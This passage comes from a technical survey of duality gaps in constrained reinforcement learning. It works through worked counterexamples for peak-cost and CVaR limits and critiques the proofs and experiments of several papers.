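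Lu and Yi test the first method on a simulated electricity network with 14 nodes and one battery, where the total overload may exceed a threshold with probability at most 0.15. The comparison method limits the expected overload to 0.15 times the threshold, which guarantees the chance constraint by Markov's inequality. With 5,000 samples per state-action pair, the first method found the best deterministic policy in all 60 trials, with a return of 4.464. The comparison method returned no policy with 10,000 samples or fewer, and even with the true model its return is 4.455. Changing the constraint lowers the return by only about 0.2% here, so in practice the methods differ more in how many samples they need.

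### Limits on peak cost

The peak cost of a run is its largest single-step cost, such as the highest load on a power line. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) shows that a problem with a limit on expected peak cost can have a duality gap even when Slater's condition holds. The counterexample has one active state and two actions. Action a₀ has reward 4 and cost 0, and ends the run. Action a₁ has reward 8 and cost 0.5, and returns to the same state. The discount factor is 0.9, and the expected peak cost may be at most 0.4.

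A memoryless agent plays a₀ with the same probability p at every step. Its expected reward is

V = (8 − 4p) / (0.1 + 0.9p).

The peak is 0 if the agent ends the run immediately and 0.5 otherwise, so its expected value is (1 − p)/2. The limit requires p ≥ 0.2. Since V falls as p rises, the best choice is p = 0.2, which gives P = 180/7, or about 25.7.

For a fixed multiplier, the Lagrangian is convex in p, so its maximum is at p = 0 or p = 1. Its values there, 80 − 0.1λ and 4 + 0.4λ, are equal at λ = 152, which gives D = 64.8 and a gap of about 39.1. A sign error in the published proof makes the multiplier −152, but the value of D is correct. Slater's condition holds because always playing a₀ gives a peak of 0.

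The counterexample has a single, known transition model, so the gap is not caused by robustness, despite the paper's title. In Ma and colleagues' counterexample, by contrast, the constraint is on an ordinary expected total, and the gap falls to zero when the model is no longer uncertain.

The gap comes from combining the maximum with memoryless policies. Once the agent has played a₁, the peak is 0.5, and playing a₁ again cannot raise it. A memoryless agent can't take advantage of this, because if it ends the run with probability 0.2 at the first step, it must do the same at every later step, which loses most of the reward.

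Suppose instead that the agent records the running maximum m, which starts at 0 and becomes max(m, c) after each cost c. While m is 0, it plays a₀ with probability 0.2. Once m is 0.5, it always plays a₁. The expected peak is still 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, but the expected reward is now 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 80 = 64.8. This equals the dual value, so the gap is zero. The memoryless agent's gap also depends on the constraint being on peak cost. If the constraint limited expected total cost instead, the zero-gap theorem would apply to that agent too.

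The same remedy works beyond this example. The expected peak is the expected final value of m, so it is linear in the occupancy measure of the augmented state. The standard argument then gives a zero gap with randomisation and slack. Recording m also adds far fewer states than recording total cost, because m can only equal its starting value or one of the single-step costs.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues attribute the gap to a loss of convexity in the occupancy measure. In their example, however, the occupancy measures of the memoryless policies that satisfy the constraint form a convex set. Let x₀ and x₁ be the expected discounted numbers of times the agent plays a₀ and a₁. For a memoryless policy, p ≥ 0.2 is equivalent to the linear inequality x₁ ≤ 4x₀. Attaching a Lagrange multiplier to that inequality gives a dual value of 180/7 and no gap, so the gap depends on how one writes the constraint,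 as it does with the quantile.

| Policies and constraint | P | D | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless, pricing the expected peak | 25.7 | 64.8 | 39.1 |
| Memoryless, pricing x₁ ≤ 4x₀ | 25.7 | 25.7 | 0 |
| Running maximum recorded, pricing the expected peak | 64.8 | 64.8 | 0 |

The gap can be closed either by rewriting the constraint, which lowers the bound to the reward a memoryless agent can achieve, or by recording the maximum, which raises the agent's reward to the original bound. The second approach gives the agent 2.5 times as much reward.

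Because of the duality gap, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues do not use a Lagrange multiplier. Their algorithm improves either the reward or the constraint at each update, depending on which of two scaled quantities is larger. In simulations of a balancing cart and a running robot, it kept the peak cost below the limit when they changed the strength of gravity. These tests do not measure how much a duality gap worsens results, because the primal-dual method used for comparison in the robot task constrains cumulative cost, not peak cost.

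The quantity in their general formulation also differs from the expected peak. Without discounting, they define the value at a state as the larger of the current cost and the expected value at the next state. Suppose a cost of 0.5 now is followed by a cost of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The expected peak is the average of 0.5 and 1, which is 0.75, but their recursion gives max(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5. The two quantities agree in the counterexample. Recording the running maximum makes the expected peak linear, but not the quantity their recursion defines.

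Even the true expected peak is an odd choice for preventing single catastrophic violations, which is their stated purpose. The optimal policy with a recorded maximum has a peak of 0.5 on 80% of runs, above the limit of 0.4. If every run had to respect that limit, the agent could only play a₀ and would earn 4. A limit on the probability that the peak exceeds 0.4 would allow intermediate cases, and it needs only a failure flag.

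## CVaR limits on total cost: a gap that randomisation does not close

A CVaR limit, CVaR(C) ≤ κ, caps the average cost of the worst fraction δ of runs. Like a limit on the probability of overspending, Pr(C > d), it depends on the probability distribution of total cost C under a given policy. Recording the cost so far makes this distribution linear in the augmented occupancy measure. That closes the gap for a limit on Pr(C > d), but not for a CVaR limit, because CVaR is not a linear function of the distribution.

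### Averaging costs and mixing laws

Averaging two random costs on every run can bring the CVaR below the average of their separate CVaRs, while tossing a coin to choose which cost to incur can raise it above that average. Suppose a fair coin determines two costs, X and Y. X is 1 on heads and 0 on tails, and Y is 2 on heads and 3 on tails. With δ = 0.1, their CVaRs are 1 and 3, which average 2. An investor who holds half of each incurs a cost of 1.5 on either heads or tails, so the CVaR is 1.5. An agent that tosses a second fair coin to choose between X and Y incurs a cost of 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, so its CVaR is 3.

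The investor averages the costs, so a low cost on one holding offsets a high cost on the other, whereas the agent averages the laws of the costs, and its toss adds risk. Acciaio and Svindland (2013), in *Are law-invariant risk functions concave on distributions?*, draw this distinction for risk measures in general. They argue that convexity is a natural requirement for functions of random costs, where it reflects the benefit of diversification, but not for functions of laws.

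Both effects follow from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula,

CVaR(C) = min over η of { η + E[(C − η)⁺] / δ }.

The expression in braces is jointly convex in the random cost C and the threshold η. Minimising a jointly convex function over one variable leaves a convex function of the other, so CVaR is convex in C.

Now fix η and vary the law of C instead. The expression is then a constant plus an expectation, which is linear in the law. CVaR is the minimum of these linear functions, one for each η, and a minimum of linear functions is concave. To see this directly, take a mixture that follows policy π₁ with probability m and π₂ otherwise, and let η* be the best threshold for the mixture. At η* the mixture's expression is the weighted average of the expressions for π₁ and π₂. Each of those is at least the policy's own CVaR, since η* may not be the best threshold for that policy. Hence

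CVaR(mixture) ≥ m CVaR(π₁) + (1 − m) CVaR(π₂),

with equality only if one threshold is optimal for both policies.

The zero-gap argument for expected costs requires the opposite inequality. It mixes the best policies for two limits, and the mixture's cost must be no higher than the average of the two policies' costs.

Acciaio and Svindland, who call CVaR "average value at risk", confirm that it is concave in the law. They also show that the mean is the only measure convex in the law among convex risk measures that depend only on the law, assign a constant cost a risk equal to that cost, and satisfy a mild continuity condition. They argue that every law is a mixture of constant costs, so if the risk of a mixture never exceeded the average risk of its parts, the risk of C would be at most E[C]. But a measure in this class is never below the mean, so it must equal the mean. CVaR equals the mean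 only when δ = 1, so for any smaller δ some mixture has a higher risk than the average of its parts.

Concavity can also make the set of permitted laws nonconvex. Suppose the one-step example also has an action that always costs 0.5. This action has a CVaR of 0.5, as does the policy that plays B with probability 0.05 and A otherwise, so both satisfy a limit of 0.5. In an even mixture of the two, 2.5% of all runs cost 1, and the rest of the worst tenth, 7.5% of all runs, cost 0.5. The mixture's CVaR is therefore 0.625, which exceeds the limit.

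Geometrically, a law satisfies the CVaR limit if

E[(C − η)⁺] ≤ δ(κ − η) for at least one η.

Each η gives a linear constraint, and the law needs to satisfy at least one of them. The permitted set is therefore a union of convex sets, which need not be convex. If the formula had a maximum instead of a minimum, the law would have to satisfy every constraint, and the resulting intersection would be convex.

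The quantile has the reverse pattern, as Acciaio and Svindland note. Diversification can raise it, which is a standard reason for preferring CVaR in finance, but a mixture's quantile never exceeds the larger of its two components' quantiles. The laws that satisfy a quantile limit therefore form a convex set, and attaching the multiplier to the equivalent limit on Pr(C > d) makes the constraint term linear in the law. No similar reformulation removes the difficulty so easily for CVaR.

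### The one-step example under a CVaR limit

The original two actions are A, with reward 0 and cost 0, and B, with reward 1 and cost 1. Let δ = 0.1 and κ = 0.5. If the agent plays B with probability q, the CVaR of its cost is min(10q, 1). The limit requires q ≤ 0.05, so P = 0.05.

The Lagrangian is

q − λ(min(10q, 1) − 0.5).

CVaR is concave in q, so subtracting it leaves a convex function, which reaches its maximum over an interval at an endpoint. Always playing A gives 0.5λ and always playing B gives 1 − 0.5λ. The larger of the two is smallest at λ = 1, where both equal 0.5. So D = 0.5, ten times the true optimum, and the gap is 0.45. Slater's condition holds because always playing A has a CVaR of 0.

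Under a chance constraint, we would next mix the two policies that are optimal at λ = 1, "always A" and "always B". Under the CVaR limit, a fair draw between them earns 0.5 but is infeasible, because half of all runs cost 1 and its CVaR is therefore 1, twice the limit. The policy that solves the problem, q = 0.05, has a Lagrangian value of 0.05 at every multiplier. The maximum is always at least 0.5, so this policy does not maximise the Lagrangian at any multiplier.

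For any κ between 0 and 1 the limit requires q ≤ δκ, so P = δκ. The two ends of the Lagrangian are κλ and 1 − (1 − κ)λ, which meet at λ = 1, so D = κ and the gap is

D − P = κ(1 − δ).

The gap approaches 1 − δ as κ approaches 1. It disappears at κ = 1, where every policy becomes feasible, and at δ = 1, where CVaR is the mean. Since D = P/δ, the dual bound is looser relative to P when δ is smaller and CVaR covers less of the tail. At δ = 0.01, the bound is 100 times P.

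The table shows the same two actions under four constraints, each with a limit of 0.5 on cost and, where it applies, δ = 0.1.

| Quantity that the multiplier prices | P | D | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Probability that cost exceeds 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Quantile of cost | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| CVaR of cost | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

More memory cannot help, because the agent makes only one decision and has no history to record. Randomising cannot help either, because q already covers every randomised policy. A better-informed agent could earn the dual value in the two-junction and peak-cost examples, but here no agent restricted to A and B can earn the dual value of 0.5 within the limit.

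The quantile's gap came from a jump in the optimum. The optimum under a CVaR limit also jumps, from δ to 1 at κ = 1, but a CVaR limit can produce a gap even without a jump. Suppose the agent may choose any cost c between 0 and 1, with or without randomising, and earns c². The best reward then rises continuously with κ. With δ = 0.1 and κ = 0.5, the best choice is c = 0.5 on every run, which earns 0.25. The dual value is still 0.5, because at λ = 1 the Lagrangian of a fixed cost c is c² − c + 0.5, which is highest at c = 0 and c = 1.

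### What the dual value measures

The dual value is the exact solution of a different problem. Consider a finite model with a fixed horizon, and let π₁, …, πₙ be its deterministic policies, including those that use the whole history. Every policy is equivalent to a mixture of these. For a fixed λ the Lagrangian is convex in the mixing weights, so some deterministic policy maximises it, and

D = min over λ ≥ 0 of max over i of { V(πᵢ) − λ(CVaR(πᵢ) − κ) }.

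This is also the dual of a linear programme that chooses the weights mᵢ:

maximise Σ mᵢV(πᵢ) subject to Σ mᵢCVaR(πᵢ) ≤ κ.

Linear programmes have no duality gap, so D is the optimum of this programme. It limits the average of the policies' CVaRs, whereas the original problem limits the CVaR of the mixture. Because CVaR is concave under mixing, the average never exceeds the CVaR of the mixture, so some mixtures are feasible in the programme but not in the original problem.

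In the one-step example, the programme gives A and B equal weight. The worst tenth of A's runs cost 0 and the worst tenth of B's runs cost 1, for an average of 0.5. But the worst tenth of all runs consists entirely of B's runs. If a company ran half its warehouses by policy A and half by policy B, the average would be the right measure for a regulator that capped the mean of the warehouses' CVaRs, but not for one concerned with the worst tenth of outcomes across the company.

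Two simple bounds show how large the gap can be when costs are non-negative. Let w(b) be the best expected reward when expected cost may be at most b. Setting η = 0 in the formula gives CVaR(C) ≤ E[C]/δ, so any policy with expected cost at most δκ satisfies the CVaR limit. In the other direction, CVaR is never below the mean. Replacing CVaR with the mean in the Lagrangian can therefore only raise its value, and D is at most the dual value for a limit of κ on expected cost. That problem has no gap under Slater's condition, so

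w(δκ) ≤ P ≤ D ≤ w(κ).

The gap is at most w(κ) − w(δκ), so it is small when raising the limit on expected cost from δκ to κ barely improves the reward. In the one-step example, w(b) = b, so the bound is κ(1 − δ), which equals the gap found above. No better bound is possible from w and δ alone.

### When the gap is zero anyway

For finite models with a fixed horizon, the equality condition for mixtures determines when the gap is zero. If the problem is feasible, this happens exactly when the linear programme has an optimal mixture whose policies all attain the minimum in the CVaR formula at the same threshold η. The mixture's CVaR then equals the average of its policies' CVaRs, so the mixture is feasible for the original problem.

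When a mixture contains only one policy, the shared-threshold condition holds trivially. This case covers problems where the policy with the highest reward already satisfies the limit, or where κ equals the CVaR of a deterministic policy that is optimal at some multiplier. In the one-step example, only κ = 0 and κ ≥ 1 qualify.

The duality gap can close when accidents are rare enough for A and B to share a threshold. If B instead costs 1 with probability 0.08 and otherwise nothing, its CVaR is 0.8. Fewer than a tenth of its runs have any cost, so its threshold is 0, the same as A's. Playing B with probability 0.625 brings the chance of an accident to 0.05 and the CVaR to 0.5, so P = 0.625. The dual value is also 0.625, at λ = 1.25. In the original example B costs 1 on every run, so its threshold is 1. Because CVaR is concave under mixing, mixing that B with A gives a CVaR above the weighted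 average of their separate CVaRs.

Fixing the threshold in advance turns the constraint into a limit on an expectation. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) uses this to build a relaxation that is exact under an additional assumption.

The gap can also close when the agent can average the costs themselves instead of their probability distributions. Suppose the agent in the one-step example can divide its effort, putting a fraction x into B and the rest into A, with reward x and cost x on every run. At x = 0.5, the cost is always 0.5, so its CVaR is also 0.5, and the agent earns the dual value of 0.5.

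Portfolio choice has this structure, since an investor can hold half of one portfolio and half of another. Hu, Pesenti and Shi (2026), in *Dynamic Portfolio Optimization under CVaR Constraints*, study an investor who trades continuously and must keep the CVaR of the loss at a final date below a limit. Trading does not move prices in their main model, so wealth is linear in the dollar amounts held, and averaging two strategies averages their final wealth in every scenario. If the set of permitted holdings and the cost and loss functions are convex, the constraint is jointly convex in the strategy and the threshold.

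Hu and colleagues use this convexity and Slater's condition to prove strong duality and an explicit bound on the optimal multiplier. They do not assume a complete market, so the investor may face risks, such as uncertain income, that no traded asset can hedge. Their algorithm adjusts the multiplier by bisection, searches for the best threshold at each multiplier, and solves an ordinary control problem for each multiplier-threshold pair.

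The strategies it finds still depend on past gains and losses. After losses the investor cuts risky holdings, but after gains keeps them and may even increase them near the final date. The investor has to track wealth to act well, just as an agent under a budget has to track its spending. The gap is zero, however, because the holdings are divisible and can be averaged, unlike a robot's routes to the left and right of an obstacle.

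### What convergence to a local saddle point promises

Borkar and Jain (2014), in *Risk-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, introduced CVaR limits into constrained MDPs. *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (2014) describes their setting as finite-horizon. They propose an iterative method for a known model and sketch a learning version that updates at two speeds, which they claim converges to the optimal policy. Searching over multipliers cannot by itself guarantee convergence to the optimal policy, because in the one-step example no multiplier makes that policy a maximiser of the Lagrangian.

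Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, make a weaker claim for a method that works with parametrised policies. They treat the threshold η as another variable to optimise. In the notation used here, their Lagrangian is

V(π) − λ( η + E[(C − η)⁺]/δ − κ ),

which the agent maximises over both π and η. Maximising over η turns the bracket back into CVaR(C) − κ, so the extra variable leaves D, and the gap, unchanged.

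The algorithm samples a batch of runs with the current policy and then makes three updates:

- It raises η if more than a fraction δ of the runs cost at least η, and lowers it if fewer do. This moves η towards the quantile.
- It changes the policy in the direction that increases reward minus λ(C − η)⁺/δ, as estimated from the runs.
- It raises λ if the estimated CVaR exceeds κ and lowers it otherwise.

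The step sizes shrink at different rates, so that the threshold η changes fastest and the multiplier λ slowest. The multiplier is therefore almost constant while the policy adapts, and the policy is almost constant while the threshold adapts. The algorithm caps λ and doubles the cap whenever λ settles there.

Chow and colleagues also give versions that update the policy after every step. These versions add the remaining-budget variable from the chance-constrained problem to the state, with the threshold η as the budget. The agent incurs a penalty of λ/δ times any shortfall when the run ends. For fixed λ and η, this gives an ordinary MDP that dynamic programming can solve.

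Their theorem is that the policies converge almost surely to a locally optimal one. The proof uses a local saddle point, which is a combination of policy, threshold and multiplier at which no small change to the policy and threshold raises the Lagrangian and no change of any size to the multiplier lowers it. The multiplier condition implies that the policy satisfies the constraint and that the penalty term is zero. The two conditions together imply that no nearby feasible policy earns more.

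The one-step example has such a point. For η between 0 and 1, the expected excess over η is q(1 − η). At λ = 0.1 the Lagrangian simplifies to

0.05 + η(q − 0.1).

At q = 0.05 and η = 0 this equals 0.05. A slightly higher η lowers it if q is below 0.1, and a negative η lowers it too. Changing λ has no effect because the constraint holds with equality. The point is therefore a local saddle point, and its policy is the constrained optimum.

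But it is not a global saddle point, because always playing B with η = 1 gives 0.95 at the same multiplier. The multiplier of 0.1 is the local slope of the optimal value as a function of κ, whereas the dual problem's multiplier of 1 is the slope of the chord up to κ = 1. An algorithm can therefore converge to a local saddle point even when the duality gap is large, and in general the policy it finds may be worse than a feasible policy further away.

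The theorem also seems to need an unstated condition. If the agent starts with q above 0.1, more than a tenth of its runs cost 1, so the CVaR is already at its maximum and a small reduction in q does not lower it. The penalty therefore has zero slope there, however large λ is, while the reward still increases with q. As η approaches 1, the policy moves away from the feasible policies and towards always playing B. λ climbs to its cap, and doubling the cap does not help. Yet the assumptions on run length, smoothness, step sizes and strict feasibility all hold if q is a smooth function of a bounded parameter and can take values below 0.05.

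A CVaR-constrained problem may have no optimal deterministic policy, even if policies can use the time, the state and the accumulated cost. In the one-step example, the only feasible deterministic policy is to play A, which earns 0, while the best randomised policy earns 0.05. Chow and colleagues cite work by Bäuerle and Ott for the opposite claim. Concavity does guarantee that some deterministic policy maximises the Lagrangian at any fixed multiplier, and that some deterministic policy minimises CVaR, but not that one solves the constrained problem.

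### A mistaken proof that CVaR is convex in the law

CVaR is convex in random costs but not, in general, in their laws. The proof of strong duality in *Risk-Sensitive Option Market Making with Arbitrage-Free eSSVI Surfaces* (Zhang, 2025) treats it as convex in both. The paper trains an agent to quote option prices. The agent maximises expected return minus a fixed weight times the CVaR of its losses, subject to limits on expected totals, such as the amount by which its quotes would allow riskless profits.

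The appendix first proves that the duality gap is zero without the CVaR term, using the usual linear programme over occupancy measures. To include CVaR, it writes the risk as a function Ψ(x) of the occupancy measure x, adds a variable z with the constraint Ψ(x) ≤ z, and penalises z in the objective. It then notes that Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula makes CVaR a "pointwise infimum of linear functionals" of the loss distribution, and concludes that Ψ is convex.

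The observation is correct but implies the opposite conclusion, because a pointwise infimum of linear functions is concave. Only a supremum would be convex. For instance, q and 1 − q are both linear in q. Their minimum peaks at q = 0.5, where their maximum is lowest.

A later proof in the same appendix includes the claim that taking the infimum over η preserves convexity. This would be true if η + E[(C − η)⁺]/δ were jointly convex in η and the law, but it contains their product and is convex only in each separately. With the actions A and B and η between 0 and 1, the expression is η + 10q(1 − η). It equals 0 at q = η = 0 and 1 at q = η = 1. At the midpoint, q = η = 0.5, it equals 3, but joint convexity would require at most 0.5.

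The example of playing B twice with one coin toss or two showed that the ordinary occupancy measure does not determine the law of total loss, so Ψ(x) is also not well defined on the original states. Adding the accumulated loss to the state would make Ψ well defined, but it would then be concave.

The theorem itself is false. Give B a reward of 2, a loss of 1 and a constraint cost of 1, and let A have none of these. Set the weight on CVaR to 1, δ to 0.1 and the limit on expected constraint cost to 0.5. The objective is 2q − min(10q, 1), subject to q ≤ 0.5. It is 0 at q = 0 and q = 0.5 and negative in between, so P = 0. The Lagrangian is convex in q, so its maximum is the larger of 0.5λ, at q = 0, and 1 − 0.5λ, at q = 1. This is smallest at λ = 1, which gives D = 0.5. The gap is therefore 0.5, although always playing A satisfies the constraint strictly and the multiplier applies only to an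 ordinary expected cost. The gap arises because the CVaR term makes the objective convex in the law, while duality requires it to be concave.

The error hardly affects Zhang's simulations. They keep the weight on CVaR at 0.01 and raise the other penalty weights on a preset schedule, so they do not depend on a zero gap.

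## Conditions under which CVaR limits have no gap

In the one-step example, a CVaR limit leaves a gap of 0.45 however the agent randomises. Some theorems give a zero gap for CVaR by changing the problem. They either keep the constraint but fix the threshold η in the CVaR formula before introducing the multiplier, or change the constraint by averaging out part of the randomness before measuring risk.

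### Fixing the threshold before choosing the multiplier

A policy meets the CVaR limit if E[(C − η)⁺] ≤ δ(κ − η) for at least one threshold η, and for a fixed η this is a limit on an expectation. Let P(η) be the best reward under that limit, so that P is the largest P(η). An agent with full memory can mix policies, so each fixed-η problem has no duality gap if some policy satisfies its limit strictly. Let L(π, η, λ) be the Lagrangian of Chow and colleagues, V(π) − λ( η + E[(C − η)⁺]/δ − κ ). If the best threshold meets that condition, then

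P = max over η of min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of L,

whereas the dual value that produced the gap is

D = min over λ ≥ 0 of max over η and π of L.

In the one-step example, with δ = 0.1, κ = 0.5 and η between 0 and 1, maximising over the agent's policies gives the bound

g(λ, η) = max(0, 1 − 10λ(1 − η)) + λ(0.5 − η).

| Threshold η | Bound at λ = 0.1 | Bound at λ = 1 | Lowest bound over all λ |
|---|---|---|---|
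| 0 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.5 | −∞ |
| Largest in column | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

No policy satisfies the limit at η = 1. If each threshold has its own multiplier, the bound at η = 1 falls to −∞ as λ grows, which eliminates that threshold. The best remaining threshold is η = 0, which gives the true optimum of 0.05. The full dual uses a single multiplier for all thresholds. At λ = 0.1, which gives the tightest bound at η = 0, the bound at η = 1 is 0.95. Raising λ to 1 lowers that bound to 0.5 but raises the bound at η = 0 to 0.5, and no other λ makes the larger of the two bounds smaller.

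The drawback is that this method requires a search over η, and P(η) need not be concave. If the example also includes an action with reward 0.02 that always costs 0.4, the best reward is 0.05 at η = 0, about 0.023 at η = 0.35 and about 0.036 at η = 0.4, and it falls again beyond that. A search that starts at η = 0.4 and takes small steps stays there and loses more than a quarter of the attainable reward. This happens because the expression in the CVaR formula is not jointly convex in η and the law, which also undermined Zhang's proof.

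With one CVaR limit, this is a search over a single threshold. In a finite model with a fixed horizon, the search only needs to try the possible values of C, since one of them always attains the minimum in the CVaR formula. Each additional CVaR limit adds its own threshold, which multiplies the number of combinations to try.

### A partial Lagrangian for per-step costs

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* builds a learning method on this order of optimisation. It covers a family of risk measures called optimized certainty equivalents. For an uncertain reward Z and a utility function g, the certainty equivalent is

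max over t of { t + E[g(Z − t)] }.

Here t is an amount counted at face value, and g assigns a value to the difference between the actual reward and t. Choosing g(u) = −(−u)⁺/δ gives the average of the worst fraction δ of rewards, which is CVaR with the sign reversed. Choosing g(u) = 1 − exp(−u) gives −log E[exp(−Z)]. For a CVaR limit on costs, t is −η.

The paper does not limit the CVaR of the total cost C. It limits the CVaR of the cost of a single step, c(s, a), with the state-action pair drawn from the occupancy measure ρ. To sample this cost, one can follow the policy, stop at a random step T that equals t with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ, and record the cost at that step. For a fixed threshold, the constraint is

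E over ρ of (c(s, a) − η)⁺ ≤ δ(κ − η),

which is linear in the ordinary occupancy measure. The agent therefore needs no record of past costs, and the zero-gap theorem of Paternain and colleagues applies directly, with (c − η)⁺ as the cost. The paper calls this a partial Lagrangian relaxation, because the threshold stays outside the dual.

The relaxation is exact under a constraint qualification, which requires a convex, compact set of thresholds that has more than one element, contains the best threshold, and satisfies Slater's condition at every threshold in the set. For example, suppose the agent repeats the choice between A and B forever, with discounting. If x is the discounted frequency of B, then the reward per step is x and the per-step CVaR is min(10x, 1), as in the one-step example. The set of thresholds from −0.05 to 0.4 satisfies the qualification, and the partial relaxation gives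 0.05.

The paper leaves open whether full strong duality holds, with the threshold inside the dual. It does not hold in general. In the repeated example, the full dual value is 0.5 per step while the optimum is 0.05, even though always playing A satisfies the constraint strictly.

In practice nobody knows the right set of thresholds in advance, so the algorithm searches a wider range and keeps λ in a bounded set that should be large enough to contain the optimal multiplier. A set that contains the optimal multiplier may still be too small to rule out infeasible thresholds. In the example, the optimal multiplier is 0.1, but with λ capped at 1, the bound at the infeasible threshold η = 1 falls only to 0.5, and the search selects η = 1 over η = 0. The cap has to exceed 1.9 for the search to select the right threshold.

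For policy classes such as neural networks that approximate every policy to within ε, the paper proves an "almost-zero" gap, meaning that the partial dual value is below P by at most a constant times ε/(1 − γ). The paper takes this rate from Paternain and colleagues, and for plain discounted sums it should again be ε/(1 − γ)². The constant grows as δ shrinks, because dividing the excess cost by δ makes the modified costs up to 1/δ times as large.

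### The learning algorithm and its tests

The algorithm can use any standard method to learn a policy that maximises the modified reward for the current λ and t. It then runs that policy and takes one gradient step in λ to lower the Lagrangian and one in t to raise it.

The convergence theorem requires much smaller steps for the threshold t than for the multiplier λ, so λ adapts to a nearly constant t. Chow and colleagues instead update the threshold fastest and the multiplier slowest. A slow threshold corresponds to the order of optimisation in P, and a slow multiplier to the order in D. The theorem guarantees only an approximately stationary point, and the bound on the number of updates grows like 1/ε⁸, where ε is the desired accuracy.

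The paper also assumes that the best value of the Lagrangian varies smoothly with λ and t. In the repeated example, this value has a kink at the optimal multiplier, λ = 0.1, where A and B are equally good. When the assumption fails, the paper suggests smoothing the value function with small random perturbations.

The experiments used simulated robots from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, as the black box. They set δ = 0.3 and added random noise to every action. They also used the same step size for λ and t, so they do not follow the separation of speeds in the theorem.

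In four navigation tasks, the cost of a step was 1 if the robot broke a safety rule and 0 otherwise, and the limit was κ = 0. The baseline was an unconstrained PPO agent.

| Task | Violations per episode, PPO | Violations per episode, CVaR limit | Reward, PPO | Reward, CVaR limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
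| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

These are averages over the last ten evaluation episodes. Eliminating violations is an achievement, though in Button it reduced the reward by nearly 90%. But the tasks are a weak test of CVaR constraints, because when costs cannot be negative, a limit of zero on the CVaR, on the mean or on the largest possible cost permits the same policies. No policy can have a CVaR below zero either, so Slater's condition fails and the duality theorem does not apply.

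Four other tasks limited the speed of running and swimming robots to half the top speed of an unconstrained agent. In these tasks the limits were positive and the constrained quantity was continuous, so CVaR differed from the mean. After up to 18 million training steps, λ and t stabilized, and t matched the speed that the robot exceeded on about 30% of steps. This suggests that training converged, but it does not show that the gap was zero, because any stationary threshold is a quantile of the current policy's costs. The paper did not compute the constrained optimum separately.

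### Per-step cost and total cost

A per-step CVaR limit treats bad steps the same whether they are spread over all runs or concentrated in a few. In the repeated example, suppose one agent plays B with probability 0.05 at every step, while another decides at the start, with probability 0.05, to play B forever. Their occupancy measures are identical, so both have a per-step CVaR of 0.5. But when the total cost C is multiplied by 1 − γ to put it on a per-step scale, its CVaR at γ = 0.99 is about 0.08 for the first agent and 0.5 for the second.

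A per-step CVaR limit bounds the CVaR of the total cost C. On any given run, (1 − γ)C is the average of the single-step cost over the random stopping time T. Since (x − η)⁺ is convex in x, averaging the cost over T before applying this function cannot increase its expectation. The CVaR of (1 − γ)C is therefore at most the per-step CVaR, so a per-step limit of (1 − γ)κ guarantees CVaR(C) ≤ κ.

The guarantee can require giving up much of the reward. An agent that alternates between A and B, starting with A, has a scaled total cost of 0.4975 on every run, again at γ = 0.99. It therefore meets a limit of 0.5 on the CVaR of the scaled total, and it earns 0.4975 per step. Its per-step CVaR is 1, because nearly half of its steps have a cost of 1. No agent can earn more than 0.05 per step under a per-step CVaR limit of 0.5.

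The total-cost version of this example has almost no duality gap, since its dual value cannot exceed 0.5. For any discount factor of at least 0.5, some fixed sequence of A and B has a scaled cost of exactly 0.5, and the gap is zero. The discounted sum averages costs within each run, as an investor does by holding two assets at once. This averaging is impossible when the agent makes only one decision.

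The paper argues that per-step CVaR guards against bad events late in a run, which discounting would otherwise hide. This is true for very small δ, since the per-step CVaR approaches the highest cost that can occur at any time. At the experiments' settings of δ = 0.3 and γ = 0.99, a guaranteed cost of 1 at step 500 adds only about 0.0002 to the CVaR if all other costs are zero. Per-step CVaR suits quantities such as speed, where each moment matters, but it is a poor substitute for a limit on spending over a whole run.

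### Solving the fixed-threshold problem for total cost

For total cost, the fixed-threshold problem needs the remaining budget b as an extra state variable, with η as the starting budget. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott introduced this approach for CVaR in 2011. Stated for costs, the smallest expected overspend from state s with budget b satisfies

u(s, b) = min over a of γE[u(s′, (b − c)/γ)].

Costs enter the right side of the equation only through the budget, so the agent gets no signal until the end of the run. The zero function also satisfies this equation, so an algorithm that starts from u = 0 stays there. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* proves that zero is the only bounded solution. The true u grows without bound as b becomes more negative, and Bäuerle and Ott's convergence guarantee covers only a restricted class of unbounded functions.

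The 2026 paper subtracts the overspend that has already happened, (−b)⁺, from u. The new function ū satisfies

ū(s, b) = min over a of { (c − b)⁺ − (−b)⁺ + γE[ū(s′, (b − c)/γ)] }.

The agent now incurs a penalty for each unit of overspending when it occurs. Without discounting, a budget of 2 and costs of 1, 3 and 1 lead to penalties of 0, 2 and 1, which add up to the final overspend of 3. The new function is bounded by the largest step cost divided by 1 − γ, and applying the recursion repeatedly converges to it from any bounded starting point. The budget range can be cut off at plus or minus this bound without loss. The paper then rounds the budget to a grid, bounds the resulting error, and gives versions for known and unknown transition probabilities.

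Its problem is to minimise CVaR, but the same charge works for a CVaR constraint. For a given multiplier λ, the agent maximises reward minus λ/δ times the charge at each step. The overspend and the rewards have the same discount factor, so the agent does not need to know the time, whereas under a chance constraint it does. One calculation covers every starting budget, so repeating it for a range of multipliers gives the whole table of bounds g(λ, η), where η is the threshold. From this table, P = max_η min_λ g(λ, η) and D = min_λ max_η g(λ, η).

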